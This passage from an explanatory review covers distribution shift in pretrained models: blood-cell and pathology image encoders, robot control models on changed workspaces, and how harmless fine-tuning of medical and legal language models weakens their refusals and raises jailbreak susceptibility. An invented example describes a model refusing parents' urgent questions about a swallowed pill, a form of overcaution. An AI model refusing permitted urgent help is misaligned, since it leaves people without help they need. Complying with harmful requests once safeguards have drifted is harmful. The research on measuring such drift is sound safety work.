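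In an invented example, a classifier uses one feature to distinguish neutrophils from lymphocytes. On the old scanner, neutrophils have the values 9, 10 and 11 equally often, and lymphocytes have 5, 6 and 7 equally often. The training data contain equal numbers of both types, so the mean is 8, and the classifier calls anything above 8 a neutrophil. The new scanner adds 1.5 to every value. A third of the lymphocytes now have the value 8.5, so the classifier misclassifies them as neutrophils.

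Adaptation in effect moves the boundary to the mean of the new batch (leaving out the division by the standard deviation). With equal numbers of both types the new mean is 9.5, which separates them perfectly. But if 90% of the cells are neutrophils, the mean is

0.90 × 11.5 + 0.10 × 7.5 = 11.1

and a third of the neutrophils, those at 10.5, are now on the wrong side. The errors in a batch of 300 cells are:

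| Batch | No adaptation | Batch mean | Class-balanced mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 neutrophils, 150 lymphocytes | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 270 neutrophils, 30 lymphocytes | 10 | 90 | 0 |

The last column shows the alternative that Sharma and Tapadiva tested. It groups the cells by the classifier's provisional labels, averages each group, and averages the group means with equal weight. In the second batch, the provisional neutrophils average 11.4 and the provisional lymphocytes 7.0. The boundary moves to 9.2, which puts every cell on the correct side.

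Sharma and Tapadiva tried six mixtures of real cells on each of the three datasets. Standardising with the batch mean helped when the cell types were balanced, but it lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 with a mixture like that of normal blood (62% neutrophils and 30% lymphocytes) and by 0.08 with 80% neutrophils. Another method, which estimates and corrects for the new class frequencies but leaves the features alone, lowered the score in all 18 combinations of mixture and dataset, as one would expect when the scanner has changed as well as the frequencies.

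The class-balanced version raised the average score in all 18 combinations, by 0.06 overall. This recovered only a small part of the loss, which was at least 0.29 for every encoder on every new dataset. The class-balanced version also lowered the scores of some individual encoders, and in batches of 16 cells with the normal-blood mixture it lowered the score almost half the time.

Class frequencies can also mislead someone choosing an encoder without labels. One selection rule favours encoders whose predictions are spread evenly over the cell types. On balanced batches, it picked the best encoder or one almost as good. On the skewed mixtures, its choice scored 0.25 to 0.37 below the best, because a good encoder's predictions for normal blood should be mostly neutrophils, and the rule penalises that imbalance. A test set with equal numbers of each type would have hidden both faults.

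### What pretraining can correct

Pretraining may still have helped. Sharma and Tapadiva also trained a network from scratch on Acevedo, and it scored lower than all 15 pretrained encoders on MLL23 (0.255) and Raabin (0.096), but higher than ten of them on Matek. The comparison is rough because it was a different kind of network and scored only 0.908 on Acevedo itself.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied more systematically when pretraining helps. For models trained from scratch, accuracy on familiar images often closely predicts accuracy on shifted images. Effective robustness is the amount by which a pretrained model's accuracy on shifted images exceeds that prediction. They measured it for 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, using 78 models trained from scratch as the baseline.

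Some pretrained models scored far above the baseline on sketches of the same kinds of object. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photos that closely resembles the original ImageNet, the best of them gained only 1.8 percentage points over the baseline. The largest model had a billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion captioned images, so size alone did not help here.

Their explanation starts from a simple linear model. Suppose one input describes an object's shape and another its tint, and no training image is tinted, so the second input is always zero. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input. The weight for tint therefore keeps its initial value, while the weight for shape ends up at the same value wherever it started. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove the general form for logistic regression:

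final weights = part fixed by the training data + part of the initial weights that the data never touch

Pretraining changes only the initial weights. In this model, it can therefore affect predictions on inputs unlike any in the training data, but it can't correct a misleading pattern within that data.

Deep networks are not linear, so the group tested the idea with four artificial changes to ImageNet. Two introduced nothing new. In one, a tint that had often matched the object's class in training became random, and in the other, common and rare classes swapped frequencies. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to either change. Pretraining helped substantially with the other two, in which the test images had tints that never appeared in training or were upside down.

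Real shifts mostly fitted the pattern. The group separated sketches that looked like ImageNet photos from those that did not, and pretraining helped far more with the sketches that did not, though only 162 sketches looked like the photos. ImageNet-V2 was an exception, because pretraining helped little even with images that the sorting method classed as unfamiliar. These may be harder photos.

Pretraining can also introduce a bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a model that was pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on ten other kinds of object. It stayed highly sensitive to tennis balls, an ImageNet category irrelevant to the new task.

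### Sixty-four photos without the bias

If pretraining lets a model handle unfamiliar inputs, the fine-tuning data may not need to be large or varied, and a small dataset is easier to clear of bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A model that learns hair colour from these photos can partly rely on gender, and then does badly on blond men. The researchers therefore divided the photos into four groups by gender and whether the person was blond, and measured accuracy on the group where the model did worst.

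A pretrained model fine-tuned on CelebA was little more robust than one trained from scratch. The group then took 32 photos of women and used an image editor to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour. The two classes in the resulting 64 images differed only in hair colour. Fine-tuning on these images produced a more robust model than fine-tuning on all of CelebA, and its overall accuracy was high. Models trained from scratch on the same kind of data needed many more images to be as accurate, and they generalised less well from women to men.

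The remedy requires someone to know which feature is misleading. In this case, that feature was also easy to edit, and there were only two categories. The equivalent in a laboratory might be to collect a few slides of every diagnosis from every scanner, so that the scanner does not predict the diagnosis. Even a few slides per scanner could be hard to collect for a rare cancer.

### Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

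Tissue slides carry traces of where they came from, because laboratories cut, stain and scan them differently. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten pathology encoders and found that all of them strongly retained these traces. The test used 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types from five medical centres. Using the features of one encoder, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the centre correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time.

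The group also found the 50 patches with the most similar features to each patch, and calculated a robustness index:

index = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same centre

Only one encoder, Virchow2, scored above 1, with 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor Phikon at 0.84.

The centre also affected the diagnoses. One classifier used Phikon-v2 and gave each patch the label of similar patches. When it chose the wrong cancer type, the closest patch of that type came from the same centre as the misclassified patch in more than 95% of cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

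In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) tested 20 encoders on tissue from 34 centres and found robustness deficits in all of them. They point out that pretraining without labels aims to capture any differences in the data, including technical ones. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, classifiers could identify from the features which hospital an image came from with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the model had linked with healthy tissue.

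That error is a dataset bias of the kind Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe, but involving the hospital instead of gender. However, more pretraining seems to help somewhat in pathology. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an earlier version of the study by Kömen and colleagues, which reported a correlation of 0.69 between an encoder's robustness and the size of its training data. Correcting stains and features after training also reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

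A signature in the features doesn't prove that a classifier relies on it. In the blood-cell benchmark, a classifier could tell from the features which of the four datasets a cell came from with 99.7% accuracy on average, even with equal proportions of cell types. Its accuracy for each encoder was unrelated to how far that encoder's score fell. Removing the directions in the features that best separated the datasets raised scores on new data by 0.06 on average, but did little for DinoBloom. A buyer would learn more from measuring errors on a new laboratory's slides than from checking whether the encoder retains a signature.

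### How fine-tuning can distort good features

When a frozen encoder isn't good enough, the obvious next step is to fine-tune all of it. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed that this can improve results on familiar images while making them worse elsewhere. They compared three methods on ten shifts, such as from satellite images of North America to images of Africa and Europe. These are the average accuracies:

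| Method | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe on a frozen encoder | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A small example shows how the damage occurs. Suppose the right answer for inputs a and b is 2a + 2b. A pretrained encoder computes the ideal feature, a + b, and the final layer multiplies it by v, which starts at 1. The value of b is zero in all the new training data. A linear probe learns v = 2 and is right for every input.

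Full fine-tuning can change the weight of a inside the feature as well as v. Both rise together from 1 until their product is 2, so each ends at √2, or about 1.41. The weight of b stays at 1 because b was always zero in training. The model now computes 2a + 1.41b, which fits the training data perfectly, but its answers are 29% too low when only b is present. The weight of the missing input was also left unchanged in the tint example, but here that does harm because the final layer has adjusted to a feature that changed for a but not for b.

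If the developer trains the final layer first, v is already 2 when full fine-tuning begins, so there is no error to correct and the feature stays intact. In real networks, features changed about a twentieth as much when the final layer was trained first. The evidence that fine-tuning changes features unevenly is weaker. In the dataset Kumar and colleagues describe most fully, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images only about 13% further than those of shifted images.

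Full fine-tuning still beat a linear probe when the shifted images closely resembled the familiar ones or the pretrained features were poor.

Later work supports the two-step method under some conditions. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) studied organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data and then adapt it to their own data. The two-step method consistently did better than the alternatives and distorted the features less. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the method gave no extra robustness against biases in the fine-tuning data. Where the original model can already do the task, they suggest combining it with the fine-tuned model, since the biased data did not influence the original.

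The second step, fine-tuning the full model, can also be a mistake if the new data are scarce or badly labelled. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that fine-tuning the full model on little data often makes it notably worse, even after training the final layer first. In *Label Noise* (2024), the two-step method scored 98% on correctly labelled photos, against 96% for a linear probe alone. With the noisiest labels, it scored 67%, against 91% for the probe. A laboratory with a few hundred hastily labelled slides may therefore get better results by leaving the encoder frozen.

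Fine-tuning can also repair features if it targets the right fault. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used contrastive training, which makes the features of matching images more alike, to weaken the influence of stain and scanner. Every pathology encoder tested became more robust on Kömen and colleagues' benchmark. Phikon-v2 improved most visibly, from 0.47 to 0.84 on a version of the index that runs up to 1, and rose from 21st to 6th place among 23 published encoders. On one of the benchmark's datasets, the features grouped tissue by class slightly less well than before.

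## Pretrained robot control models in a changed workspace

When a robot makes a wrong movement, it changes what its cameras record next, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one blood cell doesn't affect the next cell on the slide. The robot may knock over the cup it was supposed to lift, for example, and then have to deal with a cup lying on its side. Its mistakes can therefore put it in situations missing from its training data even in an unchanged workspace, and a changed workspace makes this more likely.

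### How a robot learns from demonstrations

A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions. For a robot arm, the observations are usually camera images and joint angles, and the actions are movement commands. In imitation learning, developers record a person steering the robot through a task many times, then train the policy to predict what the person did at each moment.

A vision-language-action model is a policy that also takes a written instruction. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Physical Intelligence builds one. The company starts with a model that already handles images and text, then trains it further on recordings from many kinds of robot, videos of people doing tasks, and other material from the web. The finished model predicts the next 50 movement commands, the robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and the model predicts again from new images.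 On most of the company's robots, this cycle repeats every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

Other teams can fine-tune such a model for their own robot and tasks, so it is a pretrained component, like an image encoder.

### How one error leads to others

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how badly errors can build up. Suppose a policy chooses the wrong action in a share ε of the situations that the demonstrator met, and a task takes T steps, each of which can cost at most 1. The policy's expected extra cost can then be as high as εT². If errors had no effect on later steps, it would be only εT. With one error per thousand steps and a task of 300 steps, the two figures are

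εT² = 0.001 × 300² = 90

εT = 0.001 × 300 = 0.3

The figure of 90 is a worst case. An error rate of 0.001 allows an average of 0.3 errors over the 300 situations in a demonstration. In the worst case, all of these errors fall on the first step and the policy never recovers, so 30% of runs go wrong immediately and the average loss is 0.30 × 300 = 90 steps. If the policy never recovers but errors are equally likely at every step, the average loss is about 41 steps. If it recovers at once from every error, the average loss is 0.3 steps.

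A developer who tests the policy on recorded demonstrations would measure 99.9% accuracy in all three cases. The recordings contain only situations that the demonstrator reached, so they can't show what the policy does after a mistake.

### Training on the states the policy reaches

The obvious remedy is to train the policy to correct its own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposes a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The policy attempts the task, and an expert supplies the right action for each situation the policy reaches. The developers add these examples to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat.

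If ε now stands for the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct any mistake within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. In the example, the bound is 0.3 again with u = 1 and 1.5 with u = 5. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, such as breaking a glass, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

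The training data also depends on where the developers run the method. If they run it in the source setting, they collect the mistakes that the policy makes there, but the arm will probably make different kinds of mistakes on a higher table or with a heavier gripper.

Current robot models use a looser version of this idea. The training data for π0.7 include earlier models' own attempts, some of them failures, and recordings of people stepping in to correct the robot. Labels record each attempt's speed and quality and whether it contained a mistake, so that an operator can ask for fast, high-quality, mistake-free work. Ai and colleagues found that the model did worse at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry when it was trained without the attempts recorded during evaluations. Some of those attempts came from specialised models that were very good at these tasks, so part of the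 benefit may come from copying them rather than from learning to recover.

### Changing one condition at a time

Most research groups test their models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. Models often succeed in more than 95% of runs. However, *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from shifts in object positions too small to see.

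Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven conditions separately. Their benchmark has 10,030 variants of the original tasks, and its standard rules, which *DIVA* (2026) summarises, allow training only on the original demonstrations. A year later, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran newer models on the same variants. The first four rows below are from the 2025 test and the last three from the 2026 test, with success rates in percent:

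| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77 | 1 | 4 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 19 | 32 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97 | 60 | 37 | 82 | 86 | 92 | 77 | 77 |
| π0 | 94 | 16 | 7 | 61 | 80 | 79 | 79 | 70 |
| UniVLA | 95 | 4 | 50 | 72 | 59 | 80 | 25 | 34 |
| π0.5 | 97 | 71 | 75 | 86 | 97 | 96 | 87 | 86 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 98 | 64 | 38 | 84 | 95 | 94 | 84 | 75 |
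| FastWAM | 97 | 45 | 72 | 67 | 94 | 67 | 67 | 79 |

A model's score under unchanged conditions is a poor guide to its scores under changed ones. Of the six models in the 2026 test, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest score under unchanged conditions (98.1%) and π0.5 the lowest (96.5%). But averaged over all the changes except wording, π0.5 scored 85% and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 74%.

Performance fell the most when the camera or the arm's starting pose changed. The six models averaged 58% with the camera moved and 60% with a different starting pose, compared with 95% under changed light. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) also found that two models were very sensitive to the robot's starting state but much less sensitive to diffuse light.

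Wang and colleagues suggest that moving the camera or the arm changes how the image relates to the correct movement. After someone moves the camera, a cup can appear in the same part of the image as before, although the arm now has to reach somewhere else. This is concept shift for a policy that can't tell where the camera is, because the right action for much the same input has changed. Dimming a lamp changes the image without changing the correct movement. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), one model lost less than two points each to changes in light, background and image noise, but its score fell from 89% to 10% when the camera moved.

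A second camera on the robot's wrist helps when the outside camera is moved. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 60% of these runs, while a version without the wrist camera succeeded in 17%. The benchmark moves only the outside camera, so the wrist view still matches the training data. The test is realistic for an arm moved to another bench with its wrist camera attached, but fitting a different gripper may change the wrist view too.

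### Remembered movements

OpenVLA-OFT lost only 16 points when Fei and colleagues reworded its instructions, but their other tests suggest that it often acted without using them. When they gave it no instruction at all, its success rate barely changed on one of the four groups of tasks. When they asked for a different item in the same scene, for example the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the recordings showed that models tended to carry out the original action anyway.

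Zhou and colleagues saw the same kind of behaviour in OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. When they replaced an instruction to pick up the salad dressing with "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movement. When they removed the bottle, the arm still reached for the place where it usually stood and tried to grasp it. Moving an object by more than 0.2 of the simulator's units made OpenVLA and π0 fail every time, while π0.5 still succeeded in some runs up to about 0.4 units. In one group of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of runs and the other two models in none.

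These results look much worse than π0's 70% for changed layouts in the table, probably because the layout column combines two changes, adding clutter and moving the target. When Fei and colleagues separated them, π0 and several other models performed well with clutter but much worse when the target moved.

These results suggest that the models had largely memorised movements towards fixed places. Restricting an arm with such a policy to listed workpieces would not make it safer unless something else checked what was in front of the gripper. But the models had trained on LIBERO's own demonstrations, in which each object is almost always in the same spot, so a memorised movement was enough for a near-perfect score. The failures are probably better evidence about this narrow training than about the broad pretraining before it.

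Such models don't ignore language entirely. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) added one irrelevant clause to the correct instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT's success fell to less than 1% of its normal rate. This couldn't happen if the instruction had no influence. The model seems sensitive to the form of an instruction while making little use of its meaning.

Newer models also depend on how instructions are worded. Wang and colleagues tested their six models on a separate set of paraphrases, and success rates ranged from 51% for FastWAM to 82% for UnifoLM-VLA-0. The six averaged 71% on these paraphrases but 84% on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus, so a developer who tests only one style of rewording may misjudge how much a model depends on wording.

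### Delays, faulty readings and several changes at once

Some differences between workplaces don't show up in the images. Chen and colleagues tested seven models under 22 changes, including faults in the robot's sensors and controls, with each change applied at three strengths. Success rates fell from 79–97% in the unchanged setting to an average of 40–63%.

When commands reached the arm five steps late, the models kept only 16% to 45% of their normal success. The delay makes the arm act on an outdated view, so it overshoots and the next command starts from the wrong place. Removing all readings of the robot's own position and joints left three models with 7% of their normal success or less, while the other four did about as well as when only a tenth of the readings were missing. Someone who moves a model to a robot with a slower network or a missing sensor needs to know how well that model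 tolerates the change.

The test program can also count as a changed setting. In Chen and colleagues' test, UniVLA succeeded in 79% of runs in the unchanged workspace, compared with 95% in the LIBERO-Plus test. Chen and colleagues gave every model the same time limit and the same number of steps between predictions, which may not have suited UniVLA.

Small differences between success rates can also be due to chance. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) compared 80 household runs with and without each change. After a slight camera rotation, the model still succeeded 59 times, but four runs went from success to failure and four from failure to success. A larger rotation turned 21 successes into failures and 6 failures into successes, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance.

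A real move usually changes several conditions together. π0.5 keeps about 73% of its normal success with a moved camera, 78% with a new starting pose and 90% with a new layout. If these losses were independent, all three changes together would give

0.965 × 0.73 × 0.78 × 0.90 ≈ 0.49

or a success rate of 49%, although no single change takes it below 70%. The losses may well not be independent. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) sets out a way to check, which applies six changes at once using the same values as in the separate tests.

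### Progress on the same tests

Models from autumn 2026 do much better on LIBERO-Plus. *E0.5* (2026) reports 89% over all 10,030 variants without further training, with 84% for both moved cameras and changed starting poses. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 88% overall and 96% for changed starting poses. However, it says that its method alone does not solve changed viewpoints or large rearrangements of objects.

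In *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026), a robot agent consults demonstration video clips while it works. It uses a clip to work out how to do a step, then finds each object in its own camera images. This raised its successes from 104 to 115 out of 120 variants. Taking the movement from the clip and the object's position from the camera seems a sensible way to address memorised positions, though 120 variants are a small part of the benchmark.

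General-purpose language models that control robots have the same weakness. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) tested four of them under five kinds of change, and every change lowered every model's score. Each model's smallest drop was between 0.06 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Homes the robot had never entered

The strongest evidence that robot models do not necessarily fail in new places comes from real homes. In September 2026, Figure released Helix 2.5, a model for its humanoid robot. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test the model. The robot tidied rooms, made beds and folded towels.

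Figure's pretrained model succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). Figure collected no data in the homes and did not fine-tune the model for them. A model with the same architecture, training method and task data but without the broad pretraining succeeded in only 9% of trials under the same evaluation, which is good evidence that the pretraining helped.

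Helix 2.5 still needed demonstrations of the tasks, recorded elsewhere. It used half as much of this data as its predecessor, Helix 02, which needed additional data from the place where it would work. In the 30 unseen homes, Helix 2.5 matched the success rate that Helix 02 had reached at a single familiar site.

A success rate of 56% also means 183 failed trials. This may be tolerable for towels, since somebody can fold them again, but few factories would accept it on an assembly line. The robot can correct some of its own errors. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes one of Figure's videos, in which the robot failed to grasp the last item on the floor and tried again from another angle. This kind of recovery keeps total error from growing with the square of the task's length, though one video can't show how often it works.

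Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data, with sequences of three to six instructions. It did much better than the company's two previous models. It also clearly improved on them when instructed to go against its training by putting rubbish in the bin for dishes and dishes in the bin for rubbish. A policy that only replayed memorised movements would have sorted everything the usual way.

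*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a general vision-language model instead of a vision-language-action model. The model directs a humanoid robot by choosing from a library of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up or opening a drawer. After each skill, it receives a report of what happened and can change its plan. The robot tidied a kitchen it had never been in, with no training data from there. This was a demonstration in one kitchen, so we can't tell from it how the method compares with Figure's 56%.

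### Robots with different bodies

Moving a policy to another robot changes the actions as well as the observations. The same joint commands put a longer arm's hand in a different place, so copying them exactly from the old robot would fail.

Ai and colleagues tested this with two UR5e industrial arms, which are much longer and heavier than the arms that supplied much of the training data and stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. Folding a shirt with them takes a different strategy. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of attempts, although the company had collected no folding data on this robot, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Experienced operators controlling the same arms remotely did about as well on their first tries.

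The model therefore needed no data on this task from the new robot, though recordings of the robot's arms doing other jobs may also have helped. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) goes further and presents a model that operates two-armed robots new to it without any demonstrations from them. The model works with parallel grippers, which close two flat jaws on an object. All the arms in Ai and colleagues' experiments also have parallel grippers, so a factory can't learn much from either result about robots that lift parts with suction cups.

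## Language models fine-tuned for medicine and law

Fine-tuning a language model can cause failures that its developers aren't looking for. A model fine-tuned for medicine, for example, may get better at medical questions but also comply more often with harmful requests. This is harder to notice than a robot failing to fold a shirt, which anyone watching can see.

Developers usually start by pretraining a general language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. They then train it on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions but refuses harmful requests, such as a request for help planning a poisoning. A company that wants a medical or legal assistant can fine-tune this model on text from that field. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that store the results of the earlier training.

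Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* describes early evidence, now some years old, that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety to some extent even when the training data are harmless and nobody is trying to remove the safeguards. Researchers call such training benign fine-tuning. Adopters nevertheless often assume that the model's safe behaviour survives it.

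### One hundred models and tests that disagree

The broadest study of the question so far is *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* by Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026). They point out that safety assessments typically cover only the base model, the one an adopter starts from. They examined 100 models. Some were medical and legal models already in wide use, and others were controlled adaptations of open models, which they compared with the base models.

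Widely used models are worth testing because people rely on them, but their makers chose different data and training methods, so it is hard to say what caused a good or bad score. A controlled adaptation differs from its base model only in the fine-tuning, so a change in the score must come from the fine-tuning or from chance.

The group used both general and field-specific safety tests. A general test might include a request for help building a weapon, while a medical one might include a request for help falsifying a patient's record. *MedSafetyBench* (2024) is an early medical test. The publicly available medical models evaluated in that paper, including Meditron and Med42, failed to meet the test's standards.

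Khan and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning caused large changes in measured safety, and that these changes differed from model to model. The same model often improved on some safety tests and got worse on others. Two adopters who each ran only one test could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether fine-tuning had made the same model safer.

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe by one test and safer by another. In an invented example, a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, but also 30 of 100 urgent questions from parents whose child has swallowed pills. After fine-tuning, it refuses 60 of the harmful requests and 5 of the parents' questions. Safety declines on a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, but improves on one that counts an unanswered emergency as unsafe. Averaging the two tests into one safety score would hide both changes.

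Some of the disagreement may also come from how safety is measured. A fine-tuned model can respond to a harmful request with incoherent text, which one scoring method counts as safe and another doesn't. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that the safety scores of fine-tuned models vary even with trivial changes to the set-up, so a small difference between a model and its base may be due to chance unless it persists when the training and the test are repeated.

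### Why the base model's results don't carry over

The evidence suggests that fine-tuning changes a model's test results by amounts that are neither slight nor predictable, so a base model's results can't substitute for testing the models fine-tuned from it.

*SafeTune* (2026) presents a software library for measuring and repairing this kind of drift. Its developers fine-tuned models for several fields, including medicine and law, with a single pass over harmless data, then compared each model's average refusal rate on seven tests with its rate before fine-tuning. The rate fell in 15 of 16 combinations of model and field, by as much as 64.5 percentage points. The falls varied so much that *SafeTune* recommends measuring drift for each model separately rather than inferring it from the field.

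*SafeTune* averages tests of only one kind of behaviour, refusal, which may be why its results look more uniform than the contradictory results of Khan and colleagues. Fine-tuning may usually reduce refusals while having different effects on truthfulness, bias and the handling of medical questions.

Medical fine-tuning doesn't affect every model's safety in the same way either. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their bases as controllers for a robot that attends to patients. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their bases, whereas Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. For MedGemma, the effect depended on model size. A hospital that knows only the base model's safety score therefore can't tell whether the medical version would score higher or lower.

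In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medically fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B did worse than its base model on every safety-relevant measure, including handling contradictions. It also showed stronger demographic biases. The two models have the same architecture and number of parameters, so neither explains the difference, but the comparison covers only one pair.

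There is less evidence about law. Cisco's *Fine-Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment* tested three variants of Llama-2-7B that Microsoft had published for biomedicine, finance and law. The variants were more than three times as susceptible to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, and over 22 times as likely to produce a harmful response. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. A ratio like 22 can also be high because the original model rarely gave harmful answers. If the original did so once in 1,000 prompts, the variants would do so about once in 45.

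Language is another condition that affects safety after fine-tuning. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* describes an experiment that fine-tuned models on harmless data in nine languages. The results depended heavily on the languages of the fine-tuning data and the test, and in some settings models complied with harmful prompts four times as often as before. These changes did not track general measures of ability, so stable scores on those measures would not have shown that a model was still safe. A clinic whose patients write in Spanish would learn little from an English safety test, even one run on the exact model it uses.

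The problem grows when developers fine-tune models that others have already fine-tuned, because the model may have gone through several rounds of training since its last safety test. Evidence about a modified model's safety has to come from tests of that model, regardless of who is legally responsible for it.

### Why harmless training can weaken safeguards

*Lost in Refusal* (2026) tested whether safe behaviour suffers because fine-tuning damages a model in general. This was possible because fine-tuning a model on instructions had lowered its score on its own task from 6.32 to 5.89. When the researchers applied only a quarter of the change in the model's weights, the rate of unsafe answers in Korean, as measured by an automatic checker, still rose by 4 percentage points, with no detectable fall in the task score.

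They also compared the full change with random changes of the same size. The full change raised the Korean rate by 14 points in one run, while the random ones had no detectable effect. The size of the change alone therefore can't explain the drift. In another experiment, fine-tuning made a model better at summarising news, yet the Korean rate rose by 4.5 points. These tests were exploratory, but together they make general damage an unlikely explanation for all of the drift.

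More specifically, fine-tuning may teach a model to comply. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes open chat models with up to 8 billion parameters that were fine-tuned on 5,000 real message pairs between customers and a booking service. Customers who want to change a reservation rarely ask for anything dangerous, so such data contain almost no requests that call for a refusal. The models firmly refused an average of 42.6% of the harmful prompts in a standard test before fine-tuning, and under 10% afterwards.

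This is a case of missing support, since the fine-tuning data contain no harmful requests. Fine-tuning still changes the model's answers to such requests because the model uses the same weights for every request. Fine-tuning an image encoder can similarly distort its features for inputs that are missing from the new data.

*DataShield* (2026) looked for this change in the model's internal activity, recorded at the last token of each harmful prompt before and after benign fine-tuning. It measured how far this activity pointed in two directions, one associated with recognising harm and the other with complying. Both measures rose, and harmful and harmless prompts remained easy to tell apart. *DataShield* concludes that the model can still recognise harmful requests but has a stronger tendency to comply with them.

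That fits the booking example well. However, as with the hospital signatures in pathology encoders, the model may not use this information when it answers, so the experiment doesn't show that only the tendency to comply changed.

The content of the training data also affects safety. The booking models became least safe when they were trained on messages that still contained customers' personal details. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* cites work showing that the format of harmless examples affects how much they weaken safety. The stress-testing study suggests that the biases in the medical version of Qwen3-8B may come from demographic imbalances concentrated in clinical text, but comparing one pair of models can't confirm this.

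*SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) presents a way to choose training data that limits side effects. In its medical experiment, the usual methods of choosing data improved scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but all lowered scores on a test of truthfulness. Most of the examples that helped with medicine also affected the model's truthfulness, so a developer couldn't simply remove the troublesome examples without losing useful ones. The new method reduced the side effects but sacrificed some medical accuracy.

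This conflict isn't inevitable. In one of the four settings that *SAFE-DRIFT* examined, fine-tuning improved the behaviour that the researchers wanted to protect. Fine-tuning medical models on examples from *MedSafetyBench* also made them safer, and the UltraMedical models combine medical training with safer behaviour.

### When the users change

A fine-tuned model can also fail when different people start using it, even without further training. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They used the first message of each English conversation and the model's answer.

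They divided the prompts in three ways:

- By time, into 12 successive periods, which they call months.
- By user group, according to how early people began using the service and how many prompts they sent per day.
- By place, into nine regions such as California, Paris and Tokyo.

They then trained models on one part of the data and tested them on another, for example training on prompts from California and testing on prompts from Tokyo. This gave 192 combinations of training and test data. They trained each of three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on 27 training sets, producing 81 models.

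In each combination, the model competed against an "oracle", which had the same base model but had learned from data that matched the test. For a test on Tokyo, the oracle had learned from other Tokyo prompts. Both models answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. These are the averages over the three base models:

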